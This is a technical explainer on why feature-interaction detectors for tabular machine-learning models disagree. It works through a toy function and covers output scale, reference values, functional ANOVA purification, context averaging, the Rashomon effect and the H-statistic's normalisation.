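# Why interaction detectors disagree, and why equally accurate models use different feature interactions

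## What an interaction is, and the two kinds of disagreement

A machine-learning model for tabular data takes a list of features (a driver's age, the brand of the car, the region) and returns a number, such as an expected claim rate. Two features interact in the model when the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. In motor insurance, claims might rise steeply with vehicle age for some brands and hardly at all for others. A tariff that adds one surcharge for vehicle age and another for brand will misprice some cars, whatever the two surcharges are. Analysts search trained models for interactions with interaction detectors, which are procedures that score and rank pairs or larger groups of features. Different detectors often rank different pairs highest for the same model. A single detector may also rank pairs differently in two models that predict about equally well.

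"Depends on" has an exact meaning here, which is non-additivity. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, illustrate it with a small table of outputs, of which two rows are enough:

| | Additive: x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | Effect of x₂ | Interacting: x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | Effect of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 100 | 120 | 20 | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| x₁ = 3 | 70 | 90 | 20 | 70 | 130 | 60 |

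Starting at 100, subtracting 30 when x₁ is 3, and adding 20 when x₂ is 1 gives all four outputs in the left table. No such pair of contributions reproduces the right table. A 2×2 table is additive exactly when the sum of one diagonal minus the sum of the other is zero. The left table gives 100 + 90 − 120 − 70 = 0, and the right table gives 100 + 130 − 120 − 70 = 40.

The general definition covers groups of any size. A function contains an interaction among a group of features, as Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, put it, if nobody can write the function as a sum of functions that each leave out one member of the group. For the pair (1,2) that means

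f(x) ≠ g(all features except x₁) + h(all features except x₂), whatever g and h are.

Main effects are the parts of the output that depend on one feature alone, and they can have any shape. Multiplication is the most familiar source of interaction, but sin(x₁ + x₂) also contains one. For positive features, log(x₁x₂) contains none because it equals log x₁ + log x₂. The scale of a model's output can therefore determine whether an interaction exists, and the reference values that stand in for "absent" features matter too. If three features interact as a group, every pair among them also interacts.

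We can use the definition to determine whether features interact, but not how strongly. Much of the trouble with detectors starts here, because ranking interactions requires a measure of their strength.

### The generating function, the model and the score

Tsang and colleagues trace the idea to the factorial experiments that John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert ran at the Rothamsted agricultural station in the 1840s, and to the analysis of variance that the statistician Ronald Fisher developed in the 1920s. These researchers used crop yields to look for interactions in the world. Later work often used an accurate trained model as a surrogate for the data. This is convenient, but a claim like "vehicle age interacts with brand" can now be about the function that generated the data, the trained model, or the score that a detector computed from the model.

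A model's interactions can differ from those in the generating function even when the model is good. In one simulation, Gao and Sun generated outcomes in which a single pair of features interacts, then added a noisy copy of each of the two features, correlated at 0.9 with the original. They trained boosted decision trees (with the XGBoost library) on these data and applied their own interaction test. In 19 of 20 runs, the test returned the true pair and two pairs that involve copies. With a neural network in place of the trees, it returned the true pair alone in 56 of 60 runs. The test was right about the trees, which had learned interactions on the copies at about a seventh of the true pair's strength, but the generating function contains no such interactions. Noise also leads a flexible model to learn weak interactions on nearly every pair.

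A detector computes an interaction score from the model using a particular formula, and a different formula will give a different number. Two detectors can therefore score the same pair of features differently even when neither has a bug and the model is known exactly.

### An example small enough to check by hand

Suppose a trained model computes exactly this function:

f(x) = 10x₁ + 2x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + 3x₃x₄x₅

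The five features are independent, and each is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The prediction to explain is f = 10 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 16, at the input where all five features are +1. Because the formula is known, there is no fitting error, so any disagreement between detectors comes from the detectors themselves.

Five features make ten pairs. By the definition above, four of them interact: (1,2), (3,4), (3,5) and (4,5). The group (3,4,5) interacts as well.

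Detectors will disagree about which pair of features interacts more, (1,2) or (3,4). Features 1 and 2 share a term with coefficient 2, and feature 1 also has a large main effect. Features 3 and 4 have their own term with coefficient 1 and share a larger term with feature 5.

### Many detectors on one model, one detector on many models

The first kind of disagreement occurs when different detectors are applied to the same model. The detectors measure different quantities, so more data or computing time will not make them agree. *How do features act in an individual prediction* (2026) describes the H-statistic as the fraction of variance in the model's average response to two features that the one-feature averages fail to explain. SHAP interaction values are instead computed for a single prediction. They split each feature's Shapley value (its share of the prediction under a rule from cooperative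 game theory) into a main effect and pairwise interactions. Other Shapley interaction indices distribute the prediction over groups of features up to a chosen size. Some detectors use mixed derivatives, and one, as Tsang and colleagues describe, follows large weights in a neural network from the features to hidden units they have in common.

Disagreement can also arise when the detector stays the same and the model changes. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using credit histories that the American credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition. One model adds up a separate score for each of 11 features, with no interaction terms, and has a test accuracy of 72.3%. Another is a decision tree with seven leaves and an accuracy of about 72%. The paper describes such trees as relying only on interactions, which is slightly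 overstated because a tree's output usually has main effects too. But any sensible detector would find interactions in the tree and none in the summed score, and the two models are too close in accuracy to prefer one on that basis.

Breiman (2001) named this situation the "Rashomon Effect" after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell very different stories. The effect is that a class of functions often contains many different descriptions of the data with about the same minimum error. Breiman asks the reader to imagine choosing the best five of 30 variables for a linear regression, from about 140,000 possible subsets, and writes out three equations that might result, with errors within 1% of one another. Only one variable appears in more than one of the equations. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional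 data, with new random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Breiman was concerned with which variables matter, but the FICO models show the same effect for interactions.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the idea into a definition. Fix a class of models F, a loss function L, a reference model f_ref and a tolerance ε ≥ 0. The Rashomon set is

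R(ε) = { g in F : E[L(g, Z)] ≤ E[L(f_ref, Z)] + ε },

where Z is a random data point (features and outcome) and E is the average over the population. Nobody can observe the population average, so in practice one uses the average loss on a sample, which yields the empirical Rashomon set. Conventions differ on the reference model. Fisher and colleagues specify theirs in advance, for instance a decision rule that a hospital already uses, while *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) typically measures from the model that fits the sample best. A mediocre reference lets in more models at the same ε. The class matters as much: if F holds only additive models, no member of the set can contain an interaction, whatever the data are like.

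In the worked example, models in the Rashomon set can disagree about an interaction even when the tolerance ε is small. Let f be the reference model, let the outcome be f plus independent noise, and let the loss be squared error. Products of these ±1 features are uncorrelated and have mean square 1, so dropping a term raises the expected loss by the square of its coefficient. The increase is 1 for x₃x₄, 4 for 2x₁x₂ and 9 for the three-way term. The variance of f is 100 + 4 + 1 + 9 = 114. With ε = 4, about 3.5% of that variance, the Rashomon set includes a model in which features 1 and 2 do not interact at all, as long as F contains that model.

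### Measuring agreement between rankings

How far two rankings disagree depends on the measure used to compare them. The common measures come from work on single features, and *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) defines six of them. They apply directly to rankings of feature pairs.

Top-k overlap is the share of items that the two top-k lists have in common:

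overlap(k) = |top-k of A ∩ top-k of B| / k.

A stricter version counts an item only if it also has the same position in both lists. Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole ranking. For n items without ties, it is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks, and it ranges from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all item pairs that both rankings put in the same order. Krishna and colleagues' remaining measures also account for sign.

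Suppose detector A ranks four items P, Q, R, S and detector B ranks them Q, R, S, P. Their top-3 overlap is 2/3, but the strict version, which also requires items to have the same position in both rankings, gives 0. Spearman's correlation is −0.2, and pairwise rank agreement is 0.5. Depending on the measure, one could describe these rankings as mostly agreeing or as unrelated.

Overlap should also be compared with the level expected by chance. Two random rankings of n items share, on average, a fraction k/n of their top k. That is half for the top 5 of ten pairs, and about 1% for the top 15 of the 1,225 pairs that 50 features produce. Rank correlation has a different weakness for pairs, because most pairs in a large model hardly interact. In one of Gao and Sun's benchmark functions, only ten of 435 pairs are true interactions, so a correlation over the full list would mostly reflect how two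 detectors order the other 425.

When the generating function is known, one can compare each detector's ranking with the true interactions rather than with another detector's ranking. Recall@15 is the share of truly interacting pairs that a detector places in its top 15. Gao and Sun measured it on the same trained XGBoost models and averaged it over twelve known functions. The average was 0.48 for the H-statistic and 0.88 for their own score, even though their score is essentially the H-statistic's numerator without the division.

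### The better-studied case of single features

Disagreement among explanations that score one feature at a time has had more attention, and Krishna and colleagues' study is the usual starting point. They interviewed 25 data scientists who use such explanations daily. Of these, 22 almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. The data scientists said methods conflict when they give different top features, a different order or opposite signs. All but one thought that the raw values of different methods are not comparable, which is why the measures above use only ranks and signs.

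The team then compared six methods on four datasets. LIME and KernelSHAP perturb the input and measure how the output changes, and the other four use gradients. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. The methods agreed more on which features were in the top five, but any two lists of five from seven features must share at least three. Random lists share 71% on average, just under the 75% that Krishna and colleagues set as their threshold for non-trivial disagreement. News texts leave more room to disagree because every word is a feature, and for most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same position in both lists. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were large segments, while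 two gradient methods had a rank correlation of 0.001 on individual pixels.

The disagreement on tabular data had a pattern, which is probably the most useful finding for the question of interactions. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. Agreement between the two groups was consistently poor. Krishna and colleagues point to later theoretical work in which Han and others showed that all of these methods fit a linear approximation to the model near the input, but over different neighbourhoods and with different measures of error. Methods that compute similar things agree, so random instability is not the main cause of the disagreement.

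Practitioners do not seem to resolve the conflicts on that basis. In a second study, 25 participants (12 of them from the earlier interviews) compared pairs of explanations that the researchers had picked for strong disagreement. When participants saw a conflict, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in 7.0%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and about another third were that the chosen explanation matched their intuition.

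Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of respondents use ad hoc rules for such conflicts in their own work or are unsure what to do. That percentage is based on only the 14 people who said they encounter disagreement in practice. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two proposed measuring which explanation is more faithful to the model.

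## Choices made before scoring: output scale, reference values and averaging

Some of the conflicts that practitioners settle by rule of thumb arise because the detectors ran with different settings. Before scoring, an analyst has to choose an output scale and the values that replace absent features. The analyst also has to decide how to divide the function between main effects and interactions, and whether to average over the remaining features. An analyst who keeps the software defaults may make all four choices without noticing. Each choice can change which interactions a detector finds in the same model, or how large they are.

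### Probability or logit, rate or log-rate

A logistic model sums contributions to get the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), then converts the logit into a probability p. Suppose each of two features adds 2 to the logit when it is present. The table shows the resulting probabilities for three starting logits. The interaction contrast is the diagonal difference from the previous section (the output with both features plus the output with neither, minus the two single-feature outputs).

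| Starting logit | p with neither | p with one | p with both | Contrast, logit | Contrast, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.28 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0 | −0.28 |

In the first row, adding a feature raises the probability by 10 percentage points if the other is absent and by 38 if it is present. The logit scale shows no interaction, and the probability scale shows a large one. The zero in the second row comes from symmetry around p = 0.5. For a logit β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, the mixed derivative of the probability is

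∂²p/∂x₁∂x₂ = β₁β₂ · p(1 − p)(1 − 2p),

which changes sign at p = 0.5. A third feature that does nothing except shift the starting logit can therefore reverse the interaction between the first two on the probability scale.

*Non-significant p-values?*, a paper on logistic regression, describes back-transformation as adding an interaction whether or not the analyst specified one. This is nearly always true, but the second row is an exception at particular feature values. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) starts from the coefficient of the product x₁x₂ in a logistic model. The exponential of this coefficient is a ratio of two odds ratios, so it measures interaction on the odds-ratio scale. Even when the coefficient is zero, the features can still interact on the probability scale.

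The same thing happens with counts. Suppose a policy has a base rate of 0.10 claims a year, one feature doubles the rate and another triples it, so the four rates are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60. The contrast is 0 for the log-rate and 0.20 for the rate. If the features add a and b to the log-rate and the base rate is r₀, the contrast on the rate scale is r₀(eᵃ − 1)(eᵇ − 1). It is zero only when one of the features has no effect, so no choice of base rate removes it. *Interactions between latent variables in count regression models* calls this a "natural" interaction. If the fourth rate were 0.40 instead of 0.60, the contrast would be 0 for the rate and −0.41 for the log-rate.

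Interactions in a predicted probability can be measured on at least three scales. Suppose the risk is 0.1 with neither of two features present, 0.2 with either one alone and 0.4 with both. The interaction contrast is then 0.10 for the risks themselves, 0 for their logs and 0.17 for their log-odds. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) therefore defines "no interaction" separately for each scale. In the worked example, f = 10x₁ + 2x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + 3x₃x₄x₅, four of the ten pairs of features interact. If f were a log-rate and we explained the rate, exp(f), instead, all ten would interact.

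*Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a study of how repetition makes statements seem truer, notes that nonlinear transformations can remove some interactions. But an increasing transformation keeps the order of the outputs, so it cannot remove an interaction in which the same change in one feature raises or lowers the output depending on the value of another. The first table in the previous section has such an interaction. Moving x₁ from 1 to 3 lowers the output from 100 to 70 when x₂ is 0, and raises it from 120 to 130 when x₂ is 1.

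The choice of scale has to depend on the purpose of the analysis. Gao and Sun use the log claim rate for French motor insurance data because the tariff is additive on that scale. In one of their models, subtracting the effects of vehicle age and brand leaves a residual of +0.85 for new cars of a brand coded B12. The model's claim rate for these cars is therefore 2.3 times the rate that the two effects give together, and a tariff without an interaction term would understate the model's rate by that factor. An analyst who wants to count the extra claims that two risk factors produce together should use the claim rate itself.

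### Reference values and functional ANOVA

Most detectors compare the model's output with and without certain features. A trained model needs a value for every input, so "without" means that something else takes the feature's place. Functional ANOVA is the framework in which the consequences are easiest to see. It splits a function into a constant, main effects, pairwise interactions and so on:

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁…d(x).

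F_S(x) is the model's output when the features in group S keep their values and the rest are set to reference values. The constant f₀ is the output when every feature is set to its reference value. The main effect of feature 1 is f₁ = F₁ − f₀, and the interaction of features 1 and 2 is f₁₂ = F₁₂ − f₁ − f₂ − f₀. For a larger group S, the interaction is F_S minus f₀, the main effects of its features and the interactions of all smaller groups within it.

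Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, sort explanation methods by how they fill in the missing features:

| Version | F_S(x) | What replaces the missing features |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | F(x_S, b₋S) | One fixed point b |
| Marginal | E[F(x_S, X₋S)] | Their distribution in the data, whatever x_S is |
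| Conditional | E[F(X) given X_S = x_S] | Their distribution among cases that share x_S |

The marginal version for two features is the partial-dependence surface, which is the model's mean output when the pair is set to chosen values and the other features keep their distribution in the data. Faith-Shap, one of the Shapley interaction indices, uses the baseline version, and "observational" forms of SHAP use the conditional one. Two of these methods can disagree about a pair simply because they use different versions.

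The product x₁x₂, with both features equal to 0 or 1, shows how much the reference matters. The output at (1,1) is 1, and the versions divide it as follows, with independent features in the last two rows:

| Reference | Constant | Each main effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Baseline (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal, each feature is 1 half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
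| Marginal, each feature is 1 in 90% of cases | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Over all inputs, the marginal interaction is (x₁ − q)(x₂ − q), where q is the probability that each feature equals 1. Its mean square, the interaction energy, is (q(1 − q))². This falls 87%, from 0.0625 at q = 0.5 to 0.0081 at q = 0.9, while the variance of x₁x₂ falls only from 0.1875 to 0.1539. When x₂ is nearly always 1, x₁x₂ nearly always equals x₁, so the main effects account for most of the variance.

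With more features, the reference can also change the sign of an interaction. In the worked example, when all features are +1, the pairs (1,2) and (3,4) contribute 2 and 1 under the marginal version. With a baseline of −1 for every feature, they contribute 8 and −8. The contribution of (3,4) becomes negative because x₅ is held at −1 while the detector examines that pair, which makes the coefficient of x₃x₄ equal to 1 − 3 = −2. The pair (3,5) contributes 0 under the marginal version and −12 under this baseline.

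Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the marginal and conditional versions agree when the features are independent. If the function is also linear in each feature separately, as it is in the worked example, they prove that both versions equal the baseline version with b set to the feature means. In the worked example those means are all 0, a value that no feature ever takes.

The agreement fails when features are correlated. Suppose the function is x₁ + x₂, and both features are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. Given x₁, the expected value of x₂ is 0.9x₁, so the conditional main effect of x₁ is 1.9x₁. By the same reasoning, the main effect of x₂ is 1.9x₂. Together these main effects count the shared information twice, and the interaction term corrects for this with a value of −0.9(x₁ + x₂). The conditional version therefore finds an interaction in a function that has none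 by the definition used so far. In one of Fumagalli and colleagues' simulations, with four features correlated at 0.9, the conditional main effects were equally high for all four features, although one of the features did not appear in the function.

The marginal version has a different weakness because it combines feature values that rarely or never occur together. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) warn in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* that flexible models can behave unreliably on such combinations. In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) prefer the conditional version because they think the other two put too much weight on the model's algebra and too little on the statistical structure of the data. That is a good argument if the aim is to learn about the data. But whether a given model contains an interaction depends on its algebra, so a method that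 finds interactions in x₁ + x₂ is unsuitable for testing this.

### One function, several decompositions

Some models, such as additive models with pairwise terms, come with visible components, and it is tempting to read main effects and interactions directly from them. The trouble is that the components are not unique. For any numbers α and β,

x₁x₂ = −αβ + βx₁ + αx₂ + (x₁ − α)(x₂ − β).

With α = β = 0, the whole function is interaction. With α = β = 0.5, each feature has a main effect with slope 0.5, and the interaction is (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5). Every choice of α and β gives the same predictions. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives another example. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ looks like two main effects and an interaction, but it equals (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, which looks like interaction alone.

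They define a pure interaction as variance in the outcome that no smaller set of features can account for. To find it, they move as much of the function as possible into lower-order terms, a procedure they call purification. For a pair whose effects form a table, it works like this:

1. Compute the weighted mean of each row, subtract it from the row and add it to the row feature's main effect.
2. Do the same with the columns and the column feature.
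3. Repeat until every row and column has mean zero, then move the means of the main effects into the constant.

For x₁x₂ with all four cells equally likely, the table starts with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). The row means are 0 and 0.5, and subtracting them leaves (0, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5). The column means are then −0.25 and 0.25, and subtracting those leaves (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25). This is the same interaction as (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5), with energy 0.0625. For larger groups, the procedure starts with the highest-order interactions and works down. If the features are independent, one pass per table is enough. Otherwise the procedure takes several passes, but Lengerich and colleagues prove that it converges quickly.

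Purification changes what one would conclude from real models. In boosted trees trained on California house prices, the unpurified interaction of latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, while the purified one did not. Lengerich and colleagues also reexamined a simulation study of genetic variants, which had seemed to show that random forests are poor at learning interactions. The formulas for the study's data generators looked very different, with product coefficients of 1 or −1 and various main effects. After purification, the interactions were the same size in all the generators that had one, while the main effects differed by up to a factor of three. On this reading, the forests could find interactions, and did so more readily when the features involved also had strong main effects.

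The split between main effects and interactions is unique only for a stated distribution of the features, because the row and column means depend on how that distribution weights each combination of values. Lengerich and colleagues tried uniform weights, the observed frequencies and a mixture of both. In a model that imitates the COMPAS recidivism score, the strength of the main effects varied considerably with the weights. In a model of deaths in intensive care, the risk curve for blood urea nitrogen changed shape near a value of 50. They consider the true data distribution the correct choice, but nobody knows it exactly, and it is hardest to estimate for rare combinations of features.

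Purification with the joint distribution also removes the false interaction in x₁ + x₂. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) points out that the conditional-expectation formula fails to isolate pure interactions when features are dependent. The generalised decomposition instead requires each component to be uncorrelated with every function that uses only some of its features. Under mild conditions on the distribution, exactly one decomposition meets this requirement. For x₁ + x₂, it contains two main effects and no interaction, however strongly the features are correlated.

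### Averaging over contexts

A pair's context is the values of the remaining features. In the worked example, the context of the pair (3,5) is the value of x₄, and the pair's interaction term is 3x₄ · x₃x₅. The coefficient of x₃x₅ is 3 when x₄ is +1 and −3 when x₄ is −1, so the two features interact with an energy of 9 in both contexts. But x₄ is −1 half of the time, so the coefficient averages to zero and the partial-dependence surface of (3,5) is flat.

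| Pair | Coefficient in its two contexts | Energy of the averaged surface | Average of the energies |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| (3,4) | 4 and −2 | 1 | 10 |
| (3,5) | 3 and −3 | 0 | 9 |
| (4,5) | 3 and −3 | 0 | 9 |

No other feature affects the interaction of features 1 and 2, so its coefficient is the same in every context. A detector that averages the surface first and then measures energy ranks (1,2) highest and finds only two interacting pairs. A detector that measures energy in each context and then averages the results ranks (1,2) last of the four pairs. The two columns differ by the variance of the coefficient across contexts, which is 9 for the three pairs inside the three-way term.

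The cancellation depends on the data as well as the function. If x₄ were +1 in 80% of cases, its mean would be 0.6, and the averaged surface of (3,5) would contain 1.8x₃x₅. A detector applied to the same model could therefore find the pair in one portfolio and miss it in another.

Gao and Sun acknowledge that their own method, which tests averaged surfaces, also has this blind spot. It affects benchmarks for detectors too. A common set of ten test functions counts every pair inside a higher-order term as a true interaction, in line with Tsang and colleagues' definition. Gao and Sun computed the strength of the 104 pairs labelled as true on the averaged surfaces. For 40 of them, it was below 2% of the function's standard deviation. Of those 40, 38 came from splitting a higher-order term, and the other two did not interact at all because their terms are additive over the range of the inputs.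 A detector based on averages will appear to miss many of these pairs, even though it correctly measures their strength on the averaged surfaces.

Averaging can hide interactions in plots of single features too. In a model of bicycle rentals used by Herbinger and colleagues, the effect of the hour differs between working days and other days. The usual plot averages one curve per observation into a single global curve, which represents neither kind of day well. Plotting the individual curves shows that they differ, but not which feature is responsible. Herbinger and colleagues therefore split the data into regions within which the individual curves look alike. Such a split would be difficult to find in the worked example, where the curves for x₅ have slope 3 or −3 depending on the product x₃x₄. Splitting on x₃ or x₄ alone leaves the same even mixture of slopes on both sides.

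Local scores, which explain a single prediction, avoid averaging over the inputs being explained, but they lose other information. The interaction between features 3 and 4 has a coefficient of 4 when x₅ = +1 and −2 when x₅ = −1, and a local score for an input with x₅ = +1 does not show that the coefficient can change. *How do features act in an individual prediction* also points out that a negative local score does not show whether two features substitute for each other or one switches the other off. For example, x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ and x₁ − x₁x₂ contain the same interaction term, −x₁x₂. If the features are 0 or 1, either feature alone is enough to make the first function equal 1, while in the second x₂ = 1 cancels the effect of x₁.

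Global scores built from squares do not show an interaction's sign or where it occurs. In the model of the French motor data described above, new B12 cars account for 64% of the interaction energy between vehicle age and brand. An insurer who saw only the total might add an interaction term for every combination of age and brand, even though most of the effect comes from one combination.

### Synergy and redundancy

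Correlated features can lead equally accurate models to learn different interactions. They also give the word "interaction" two meanings under the conditional version. Enouen and Liu separate these by the covariance between an interaction component f_S(X) and the model's output F(X), calling the interaction synergy if the covariance is positive and redundancy if it is negative. The product of two independent features with mean zero is a synergy. In the additive example with correlation 0.9, the component −0.9(x₁ + x₂) is a redundancy, with a covariance of −3.42 with the output. The two main effects have a combined covariance of 7.22 with the output, which includes some double counting, and the negative component corrects this by bringing the total down to 3.8, the variance of the output.

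Fumagalli and colleagues find a negative pairwise effect between latitude and longitude in a model of California house prices, and interpret it as redundancy. Their measure is the variance of the model's average response to both features minus the variances of the two single-feature responses. If the features were independent, this would equal the variance of the interaction and could not be negative, so the negative value reflects the dependence between the two coordinates. The model may still contain an interaction between them, with its positive contribution outweighed by a negative one from the correlation. Enouen and Liu prove that Shapley-type scores, including those for interactions, cannot in general distinguish synergy from redundancy.

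## The H-statistic and its division by main effects

The H-statistic is the most widely used global interaction score. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) proposed it to test whether two features interact in a model. The H-statistic fixes several of these choices in advance, since it uses the marginal version of "absent" and averages over contexts before measuring anything. It also divides a pair's interaction energy by the total variation of that pair's surface, so it can rank pairs very differently from the energy alone.

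### From a surface to a score

Gao and Sun compute the score for a pair of features on a grid:

1. Choose values for each feature and give them weights. Continuous features get equally weighted quantiles, and categories get their frequencies.
2. Compute the partial-dependence surface F(a, b) at each combination of values, averaging over many rows of the data.
3. From each cell, subtract the row mean and the column mean, then add back the overall mean. This leaves a residual r(a, b).
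4. Square the residuals and take their weighted mean, which is the interaction energy Δ.
5. Divide Δ by the weighted mean squared distance of the surface from its overall mean.

In the worked example, f = 10x₁ + 2x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + 3x₃x₄x₅, the surface for features 1 and 2 is 10x₁ + 2x₁x₂, because the other terms average to zero:

| | x₂ = −1 | x₂ = +1 | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = −1 | −8 | −12 | −10 |
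| x₁ = +1 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Column mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The residuals are 2 and −2 in the first row and −2 and 2 in the second, so Δ = 4. The total variation is (64 + 144 + 64 + 144)/4 = 104, and H² = 4/104 ≈ 0.04.

The other 100 units of variation come from main effects. Any surface can be written as F(a, b) = μ + α(a) + β(b) + r(a, b), where μ is the overall mean and α and β are the main effects, each with mean zero. Let M be the mean square of α plus the mean square of β. The total variation equals M + Δ because all the cross-products average to zero. On a grid with product weights, the mean of αβ is the mean of α times the mean of β, which is zero. For αr, hold a fixed and average over b: α(a) stays constant and the residuals in that row average to zero. The same argument works for βr. Therefore

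H² = Δ / (M + Δ).

Friedman and Popescu's original formula evaluates the surface at the observed feature values instead of on a grid. The two versions agree up to sampling error when the features are independent, but the cross-products can be nonzero when the features are correlated.

The ten pairs in the worked example score as follows:

| Pairs | Δ | M | H² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 4 | 100 | 0.04 |
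| (3,4) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,3), (1,4), (1,5) | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| (3,5), (4,5) | 0 | 0 | 0/0 |
| (2,3), (2,4), (2,5) | 0 | 0 | 0/0 |

Energy ranks (1,2) first, and H² ranks (3,4) first. For half of the pairs, the surface is flat and H² is undefined. Two of these pairs, (3,5) and (4,5), do interact, but their interactions cancel in the average.

### When the division reverses a ranking

Gao and Sun give the exact condition for a reversal. Suppose pairs u and v both have positive energy and u has more of it. Dividing the numerator and denominator of H² by Δ gives

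H² = 1 / (1 + M/Δ),

which falls as M/Δ rises. H² therefore ranks v above u exactly when M/Δ is larger for u than for v. In the worked example, M/Δ is 25 for (1,2) and 0 for (3,4).

If all pairs had the same main-effect energy, both scores would rank them in the same order. Two pairs swap order when the one with the stronger interaction exceeds the other by a larger factor in main-effect energy than in interaction energy. For example, a pair with four times the interaction energy of another ranks below it after the division if it has more than four times the main-effect energy.

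Adding a function of a single feature to the model never changes any pair's energy, but it can push H² towards zero. If the interaction term stayed 2x₁x₂ but the first term of f were x₁ instead of 10x₁, the pair (1,2) would have H² = 0.8. With 100x₁ as the first term, it would have H² = 0.0004.

### Surfaces that are almost flat

Suppose the generating function has no x₃x₄ term, but the trained model contains εx₃x₄ because it fitted noise. The pair's energy and total variation are both ε², so H² is 1 for any nonzero ε, even at ε = 0.001, where the energy is one millionth. More training data may shrink ε, but the false pair will stay at the top of the ranking until ε is exactly zero.

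H² depends on the shape of a surface but not on its size. A tiny surface scores 0 if it is purely additive and 1 if it is shaped like a product, so no value assigned to the flat surface would make H² continuous there.

Energy does not have this problem, and Gao and Sun prove a guarantee for it. Let d be the smallest root-mean-square residual among the pairs whose true averaged surfaces are not additive, and suppose every estimated surface is within a root-mean-square distance e of the true one. Removing main effects cannot increase the distance between two surfaces, so each of these pairs keeps a residual of at least d − e, and every other pair has a residual of at most e. If e is less than d/2, these pairs all rank above the others. In the worked example d = 1, so errors below 0.5 put (1,2) and (3,4) in the top two places. The guarantee does not extend to (3,5) and (4,5), because their averaged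 surfaces are flat.

The number of pairs that can produce a misleading H² also grows quickly, from 190 with 20 irrelevant features to 780 with 40. Each of these pairs has a nearly flat surface, and some will have a non-additive shape by chance.

### Both scores on the same models

The division accounts for the gap in Recall@15 mentioned earlier, 0.48 for H² against 0.88 for energy. Gao and Sun computed both scores on the same grids and XGBoost models, with 10,000 rows and 32 random seeds for each of the twelve functions. Average precision, which reflects the whole ranking, was 0.38 for H² and 0.90 for energy.

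For 96 of the runs, they recorded the scores of every pair and compared each true pair with each false pair from the same run, which gave 353,744 comparisons. Energy ranked the true pair higher in 99.4% of them, and H² reversed 7.5% of those. In the reversed comparisons, the median M/Δ was 736 for the true pair and 103 for the false one, which correspond to H² values of about 0.001 and 0.01.

A reversal rate of 7.5% can cut recall almost in half because false pairs far outnumber true ones. A run with 435 pairs, ten of them true, has 425 false pairs. If 7.5% of those, or about 32, rank above a true pair, that pair misses the top 15.

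In one such run, the ten true pairs had the ten highest energies, but only five of them were in the top 15 by H². The other ten were pairs of irrelevant features with energies between 10⁻⁸ and 3 × 10⁻⁷, at least four orders of magnitude below that of the weakest true pair. Across the 96 runs, 88% of the false pairs in the top 15 by H² consisted of two irrelevant features.

### A share of what?

The main reply to this criticism is that H² was designed to measure the share of a pair's joint effect that is non-additive. An analyst can use this share to judge whether two one-feature plots can replace the two-feature plot. In the worked example, the one-feature plots for (1,2) leave out only 4% of the variation in the surface, while those for (3,4) are both flat and leave out all of it.

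Friedman and Popescu warned that an interaction can be highly significant by their statistic and still have little influence on the model. For analysts who care about influence, they suggested replacing the denominator with the total variation of the model's predictions. All pairs then have the same denominator, so the ranking is the same as for energy. In the worked example, the variance of f is 114, so (1,2) scores 4/114 = 0.035 and (3,4) scores 1/114 = 0.009.

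Their procedure also filters features before it scores any pairs. The analyst drops features with little influence on the predictions, then tests whether each remaining feature interacts with any other feature. This test divides by the variation of the whole model. Only features that pass go on to pairwise scoring, so few pairs of irrelevant features should be scored. Gao and Sun scored every pair, so their Recall@15 for H² probably understates how well the full 2008 procedure would do.

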